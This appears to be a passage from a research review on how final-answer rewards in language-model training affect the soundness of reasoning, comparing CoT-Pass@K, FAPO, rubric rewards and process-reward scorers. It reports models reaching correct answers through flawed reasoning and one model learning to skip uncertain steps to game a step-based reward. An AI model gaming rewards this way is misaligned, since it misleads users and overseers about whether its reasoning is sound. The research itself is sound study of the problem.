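They blame a mismatch between training and use. Training constrains only the total score of a response, but users read off the scores of its parts. Suppose a correct three-step response should have a total of +0.9. The training loss is the same whether the steps score 0.3 each or the first step scores 0.9 and the others nothing. Many responses with the same opening would settle the matter, because their different outcomes would determine how much the opening deserves. Long responses soon diverge, though, so the data leave much of the division open. The model can then attach a high score to formatting, or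 to anything else that tends to accompany success. (Jia and colleagues' lemma leaves the same freedom.)

Their alternative trains on every prefix. It labels each prefix of a correct response 1 and each prefix of a wrong response 0, then trains the average log-ratio per token up to that point to predict the label. Each label is therefore the result of one continuation, and the average over many responses estimates the chance of success from that prefix. This raised one score from 23.8 to 32.1 and another from 25.4 to 39.1.

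The next table compares the two training methods on both tasks. Selection is average best-of-N accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, and location is average F1 on ProcessBench with each step scored separately.

| Starting model | Selection, implicit PRM | Selection, prefix training | Location, implicit PRM | Location, prefix training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
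| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

On three of the four models, best-of-N selection hardly changed while error location improved by 3 to 8 points. A good best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can find errors. The two abilities also diverged for EndoRM, another method in the test, which takes token scores from the fine-tuned model itself without further training on outcomes. On Qwen3-0.6B, it was worse than the implicit PRM at selection (21.2 against 25.1) but better at locating errors (30.6 against 25.4).

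Gao and colleagues also found that giving more weight to late prefixes during training improved selection but worsened location, while giving more weight to early prefixes did the reverse. This makes sense because the end of a response is the best indicator of whether its answer is right, but the first error often comes early.

Some researchers think the log-ratio itself is a problem. Gao and colleagues cite *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2026), by Razin and colleagues, as evidence that log-ratio scores rely on superficial features of the tokens and are more sensitive to changes in wording than scores from explicit reward models. Explicit reward models compute a score from the model's internal representation of the text, and they seem to handle unfamiliar text better. ProcessBench tests scorers on unfamiliar text, since its solutions are formatted differently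 from the responses the scorers learned from. But prefix training keeps the log-ratio and changes only what it is trained to predict. Its large gain on the smallest model suggests that much of that model's difficulty came from the training target.

Even the improved scores are rough estimates of value. In a test on 2,500 possible next tokens, the change in score from adding a token had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether a single continuation then succeeded. A low correlation is unsurprising, because one continuation is a noisy measure and one token rarely decides the outcome. The accumulated score of a prefix did somewhat better. Given one prefix whose continuation succeeded and one whose continuation failed, it would score the successful one higher about 64% of the time.

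Even with better estimates, the main difficulty would remain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a prefix containing an error gets a label of 1 if the response later recovers, because they are training the scorer to predict eventual success. Most flawed solutions in ProcessBench don't expose this weakness. Of the 2,221 solutions with an error, 1,700 end in a wrong answer, and in those a drop in the chance of success helps locate the error. The other 521 are flawed positives, in which the error may not have lowered the chance of success at all. The average F1 scores combine the two groups, so a scorer could improve considerably without getting better at detecting the flawed steps that a final-answer reward misses.

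## What happens to the soundness of reasoning during outcome-rewarded training?

The relevant measure here is the share of correct answers whose reasoning is also correct, which can't be determined from accuracy alone. Case A below is the invented example from earlier, in which flawed positives remain a third of correct answers. Case B ends with the same accuracy but far fewer flawed positives.

| | Sound and correct | Flawed but correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Sound share of correct answers |
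|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 70% | 30% | 67% |
| After training, case A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% | 67% |
| After training, case B | 85% | 5% | 10% | 90% | 94% |

An answer checker gives the same grades in cases A and B, so a person or another model has to read the reasoning to tell them apart.

In an early comparison on grade-school mathematics, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that supervising only final answers gave about the same final-answer error rate as supervising the steps. But to get few reasoning errors, they needed feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. Their best results cut the final-answer error rate from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the rate of reasoning errors among solutions with correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%. These systems combined several kinds of training with selection among sampled solutions,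 so the figures don't isolate the effect of a final-answer reward.

### Counting only sound successes

The recent dispute began with a different measure, Pass@K, which is the chance that at least one of K attempts at a question has the correct final answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after final-answer training. The trained model scored higher at K = 1, but the base model overtook it as K grew. Wen and colleagues summarise the paper as claiming that the base model already contains every correct reasoning path, and that training only makes those paths easier to sample while narrowing the range of problems the model can solve.

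Wen and colleagues reply that Pass@K gives credit for correct answers even when the reasoning behind them is bad. This matters most when K is large. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a Pass@1024 of 64%.

Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought. To estimate it, they sample G attempts at a question and count the number D that meet both conditions. The chance that K attempts drawn from the G include at least one of these is

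1 − (ways to choose K attempts from the other G − D) / (ways to choose K attempts from all G)

Ordinary Pass@K uses the same formula with the number of correct answers in place of D. Suppose 4 of 10 attempts have the correct answer, but only 1 of those 4 has correct reasoning.

| K | Pass@K | CoT-Pass@K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | 98% | 50% |

Wen and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with final-answer rewards using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. There were far too many solutions for people to read, so a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning in each one three times. The team reported results separately for solutions with at least one, at least two, and all three verdicts favourable.

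The rules trade one kind of mistake for another. Suppose each reading is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Flawed solutions that pass | Sound solutions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| All three favourable | 0.8% | 49% |
| Majority favourable | 10% | 10% |
| At least one favourable | 49% | 0.8% |

A result that holds under all three rules is therefore more convincing than one that holds under only one. But the three readings come from the same model with the same prompt, so if the judge misinterprets a problem, it may well repeat the mistake each time. Voting then removes much less error than the table suggests.

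On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had reported, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the base model's training-data cutoff, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

One of the base model's solutions shows what the stricter measure filters out. In the problem, a rhombus has its corners on a hyperbola, and its diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number below every possible value of BD², the square of one diagonal. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, then misplaced a corner for a square with that diagonal. Placing the corner correctly would have given 960, but the two errors together gave the correct answer, 480.

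The other benchmarks gave less support. The gap was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model could already solve most problems soundly within a few attempts. The problems may have been easy, or the model may have seen them before, and Wen and colleagues say they can't tell which without knowing its training data. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions and free-form answers. The training questions were all math problems with whole-number answers.

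Leniency in the judge is unlikely to explain the AIME gap, because it would mainly help the model with more flawed positives, which was the base model. Excessive strictness is a more plausible explanation. The judge's instructions count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so a model that writes out more of its working could pass more often without reasoning any better. The published examples do contain serious errors by the base model, but they are a handful of cases that the team selected.

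If the gap is real, final-answer training made sound solutions to hard problems much more common. This counts against the view that training only helps a model reach answers it could already justify within about a thousand attempts, but it doesn't show that training created new reasoning paths. If training raises the rate of sound solutions to a problem from one in 100,000 attempts to one in 100, the chance that 1,024 attempts include at least one rises from about 1% to nearly 100%. The gap at K = 1,024 would then be nearly as wide as possible, even though the base model could already produce sound solutions.

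### A sound share that rises slowly

CoT-Pass@K can rise without flawed reasoning becoming less common among correct answers. In case A above, CoT-Pass@1 rises from 20% to 60%, while the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays at a third. Wen and colleagues therefore also directly measured the share of correct answers with sound reasoning during a training run.

They repeated the DAPO training on Qwen2.5-32B, which took more than two weeks on 32 processors. Their run reached about 44% accuracy on AIME 2024, below the 50% that DAPO's developers had reported. Before training, they sampled 64 attempts from the base model at each of the 17,000 training questions, and called a question easy if any attempt was correct and hard otherwise.

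The share of correct answers reached by sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training and kept rising on both easy and hard questions. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within 20 steps of 16 gradient updates each. These results are the best direct evidence that final-answer training can increase sound reasoning faster than flawed reasoning that reaches correct answers. They also go beyond the paper's theorem, which concerns the share of correct chains among all responses.

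The effect was limited in the same run. After 180 steps, the model answered most easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning. Because so few wrong answers remain on these questions, a final-answer reward can do little more to improve the reasoning. On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues call improving that share "a slow and challenging process".

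### A flawed share that stays near 30%

Ding and colleagues found no such improvement in a smaller model. They first measured three starting models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on the DAPO training questions, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. Between 20% and 40% of the models' correct rollouts were flawed positives.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a final-answer reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct rollouts that were flawed stayed at about 30%. Sound solutions and flawed positives therefore grew at about the same rate, as in case A. The idealised calculations for training with a reference penalty predict the same pattern, but this doesn't confirm their explanation, since other mechanisms could also produce a constant share.

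The result also conflicts with a simple reading of the team's own comparison across questions, which suggested that flawed positives would become rarer as accuracy rose.

To find out whether the flawed positives mattered, Ding and colleagues repeated the training but gave any flawed positive that Qwen3-32B detected the same reward as a wrong answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first than in ordinary training but ended up well above it. They conclude that flawed positives help early and hinder later. Early on, sound solutions are rare, so flawed positives provide many of the rewards, and a rollout with one bad step may still contain useful steps. Once the model can produce sound solutions, rewarding flawed ones equally does not favor the sound ones.

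Their method, FAPO, automatically treats flawed positives differently as the model improves. A sound solution with a correct answer earns 1, a flawed positive earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. A flawed positive therefore has a positive advantage while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and a negative one once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. The next table shows the advantages for the shares before training and in case A, without dividing by the standard deviation.

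| Shares (sound, flawed, wrong) | Advantage of a flawed positive, ordinary reward (1 or −1) | Advantage of a flawed positive, FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10%, 70% | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | +0.2 | −0.5 |

Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on labels from Qwen3-32B and used it to detect the flaws during training. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in the study by Wen and colleagues, with and without the penalty. GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

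| Test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, ordinary reward | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

A language model judged which answers counted as flawed in the table. People also checked 20 correct answers per model on each test and found 15 flawed positives in 60 after ordinary training and 9 in 60 with FAPO. This difference is in the same direction as the table's, but the samples are small and it could be due to chance. The penalty made little difference on GPQA-Diamond, where the model can guess among four options and the questions cover a different subject from the training questions.

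The timing of the penalty complicates the idea that flawed positives are useful early in training. In further runs with the 7B model, the team varied the ratio of sound solutions to wrong answers at which a flawed positive's advantage turns negative.

| When the penalty starts to make flawed positives less likely | Score |
|---|---|
| Never (ordinary reward) | 32.1 |
| When sound solutions are twice as common as wrong answers | 34.6 |
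| When the two are equally common | 36.8 |
| When sound solutions are half as common as wrong answers | 39.6 |

The earliest change gave the best score. Flawed positives may speed up the start of training, but in these runs the model did better when training stopped rewarding them before sound solutions became the majority.

### Rewarding the working as well as the answer

Mang and colleagues replaced the final-answer reward with rubric scores. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, designed to catch the kinds of flaw in their taxonomy. A model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base then used the rubric to score each solution from 0 to 10. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on about 9,000 problems, once with these scores as the reward and once with a final-answer reward, keeping all other settings the same.

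The evaluation used Verified Pass@K, which works like CoT-Pass@K but with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge. The table gives results for AIME 2024. Its ordinary Pass@1024 figures are calculated from the published gaps between Pass@K and Verified Pass@K.

| Training reward | Pass@1024 | Verified Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric | 83.9% | 62.6% |

The rubric-trained model found verified solutions to more than twice as many problems. Miracle steps, in which a correct result appears without a valid derivation, fell by 71%, from 175 cases to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to longer, more detailed solutions, which allow more small slips.

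These counts leave out flawed solutions that received full marks under the rubric, because a rubric reward can't correct a flaw it doesn't detect. That is reasonable for studying how the reward works, but it means the 71% drop doesn't cover all miracle steps. In a separate test of the scoring model, 17.6% of the correct-answer solutions it scored 10 out of 10 were flawed.

The human labels, which gave the earlier figure of 38% for final-answer training, suggest a smaller change in the flawed share.

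| Training reward | Correct answers checked | Sound | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 403 | 251 | 152 | 38% |
| Rubric | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33% |

Both models wrote four responses per question. The rubric-trained model produced 53 more sound solutions than the other model and almost exactly the same number of flawed positives. The drop in the flawed share is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3 percentage points, and accounting for repeated answers to the same question would make it even less certain. In this four-benchmark sample, the rubric reward mostly turned wrong answers into sound ones. It did much less to remove flawed positives than the figures for AIME and miracle steps suggest.

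### What better rewards can and can't show

In both experiments, with the same starting model and questions, a reward that took the reasoning into account led to more sound solutions than a final-answer reward did. The flaws this reward removed were therefore not an unavoidable result of the model's size or the difficulty of the problems.

But the better rewards also add information. A rubric from Gemini-2.5-Pro reflects a much stronger model's understanding of what a proof of that problem needs. Under the rubric, a promising solution with the wrong answer can receive 6 out of 10 instead of nothing. Much of the gain in Verified Pass@1024 could come from this guidance. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubric format from that of the teacher model. They would have liked to compare rubrics with direct scoring by Gemini, but estimate that this would take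 about 200 calls per problem instead of one.

FAPO is a cleaner test because it changes only the reward for flawed positives. Wrong answers get no partial credit, so failed attempts provide no extra training signal. But the judge must still identify flawed solutions, and its ability to do so originally came from a model trained on far more than the final answers to these questions.

Neither experiment shows that final-answer training caused the flaws. That would require comparing the model before and after training, and case A shows why the result can differ from a comparison between rewards. A better reward might have reduced the flawed share from a third to a tenth, while the final-answer reward left it at a third.

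Rewarding steps can also create flaws. Ding and colleagues rewarded a model based on the proportion of steps before the first detected error, and the model learned to skip uncertain steps. Accuracy rose at first and then stalled, and the solutions contained more of the unexplained jumps that a process reward is supposed to prevent.

### Improvement on some questions and not others

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) suggests that an average over all the training questions can hide two different trends. Chen, He and Zhao trained small models with GRPO and looked at questions that the models initially solved less than 10% of the time. Success rose on some of these questions during training but was still below 10% on others at the end, even though the model had occasionally found the right answer and been rewarded. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 26%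 of the difficult questions fell into the first group in all three training runs and 30% into the second.

GPT-5-mini then rated the reasoning in correct answers on a scale from 0 to 5. On the questions that the trained model learned, the ratings rose substantially early in training. Ratings on the other questions started lower and stayed low for many of them, so the gap between the groups widened.

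In one example from the second group, the model had to find the volume of the region where x, y and z are non-negative and |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so its volume is 32. The model instead described a flat square with sides of length 16, multiplied its area of 256 by an unexplained 1/8, and also got 32.

More rewards for correct answers didn't close the gap. Chen and colleagues made sure that each group of eight rollouts contained exactly one correct one, reusing earlier successes where necessary. Relaxing the clipping rule and removing the reference penalty didn't close the gap either. These questions differed from others in the direction of the gradients from their correct rollouts.

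This bears on the argument that sound methods prevail because they receive credit from many questions at once. Reasoning improved along with accuracy on questions that push the parameters in similar directions. On isolated questions, which lack this overlap, progress on other questions barely helped. Training only on the easier and learnable questions also failed to improve the reasoning on the rest. Flawed solutions to the isolated questions didn't become dominant, since success on those questions stayed low. When training continued for longer, though, the reward on some of them rose sharply while accuracy on held-out questions fell, which looks more like memorisation than better reasoning.

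### Why the measurements disagree

Most of these findings are compatible. The number of sound solutions can grow, as Wen and colleagues found on AIME, while the share of correct answers with sound reasoning stays the same. But that share rose in Wen and colleagues' training run, which conflicts with Ding and colleagues' finding that the share with flawed reasoning stayed constant in theirs.

| Study | Starting model | Judge of the reasoning | Errors that the model later corrects | Result of final-answer training |
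|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, three readings | Instructions don't mention them | Flawed share falls, but many flaws remain |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-32B | Can count as flaws | Flawed share stays near 30% |
| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | People and Gemini-2.5-Pro | Don't count as flaws | 38% flawed at the end |
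| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | GPT-5-mini, ratings from 0 to 5 | Not specified | Quality rises on some questions only |

Both runs used the DAPO set, so the training questions can't explain the conflict, but the starting models could explain part of it. When Ding and colleagues trained the 32B model with an ordinary reward, it ended with flawed shares of 15.5% and 10.9% on the two AIME tests, well below 30%. But these figures come from test questions at the end of training, so they don't show whether the share had fallen.

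Counting corrected errors as flaws could also hide a decline in uncorrected ones. Suppose that early in training, 28% of correct answers rest on an uncorrected flaw and another 2% contain an error that the model later fixes. By the end, these shares are 18% and 12% because the model has learned to check its work. A judge that ignores corrected errors would report a drop from 28% to 18%, while one that counts them would report 30% both times. Ding and colleagues say that a correct answer that depends heavily on long self-correction could be regarded as a kind of flawed positive. In their published prompt, they ask for the earliest error and don't exempt errors that the model repairs.

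A judge's accuracy can change during training too. Suppose the share of flawed solutions stays at 30%, but solutions become longer and harder to check. If the judge catches 90% of the flawed solutions at first and 60% later, the measured share would fall from 27% to 18%. Qwen3-32B seems reliable on average. Compared with human labels on a set of correct answers, it had a precision of 85% and a recall of 91%, so it flagged about 7% more solutions than people did. Wen and colleagues checked their 8B judge by hand on difficult cases but give no comparable error rates. Neither team reports how its judge's accuracy changed during training.

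The averaging method may matter as much as the judge. Wen and colleagues calculate the sound share for each question and then average over questions. Ding and colleagues appear to pool all correct rollouts, which gives more weight to questions the model often solves. The next table shows an invented case with equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
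| Success rate on easy questions | 60% | 90% |
| Flawed share on easy questions | 20% | 12% |
| Success rate on hard questions | 10% | 50% |
| Flawed share on hard questions | 60% | 50% |
| Flawed share, averaged over questions | 40% | 31% |
| Flawed share, all correct rollouts pooled | 26% | 26% |

Reasoning improves on both kinds of question, but the pooled share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays the same because training adds many correct answers to hard questions, where flaws are more common. This difference alone could reproduce the conflict. It would also mean that reasoning could have improved on individual questions even though the 30% stayed constant.

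Other studies use similar names for different measures. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a "CoT-Pass@1" that requires only a correct final answer, and measures the validity of the reasoning separately. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether cutting the reasoning short changes the model's answer, and whether an outside checker can recover the answer from the reasoning. On some tasks, trained models scored close to zero on both measures, apparently because they could solve the tasks without any written reasoning. Valid reasoning may have no influence on the answer, so a low score on the test that cuts reasoning short doesn't imply that the reasoning is flawed.

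The most direct way to settle the conflict would be to save models at several points in both training runs, have the same judges and some human annotators read the models' correct answers to a fixed set of questions, and report the results both with and without corrected errors.
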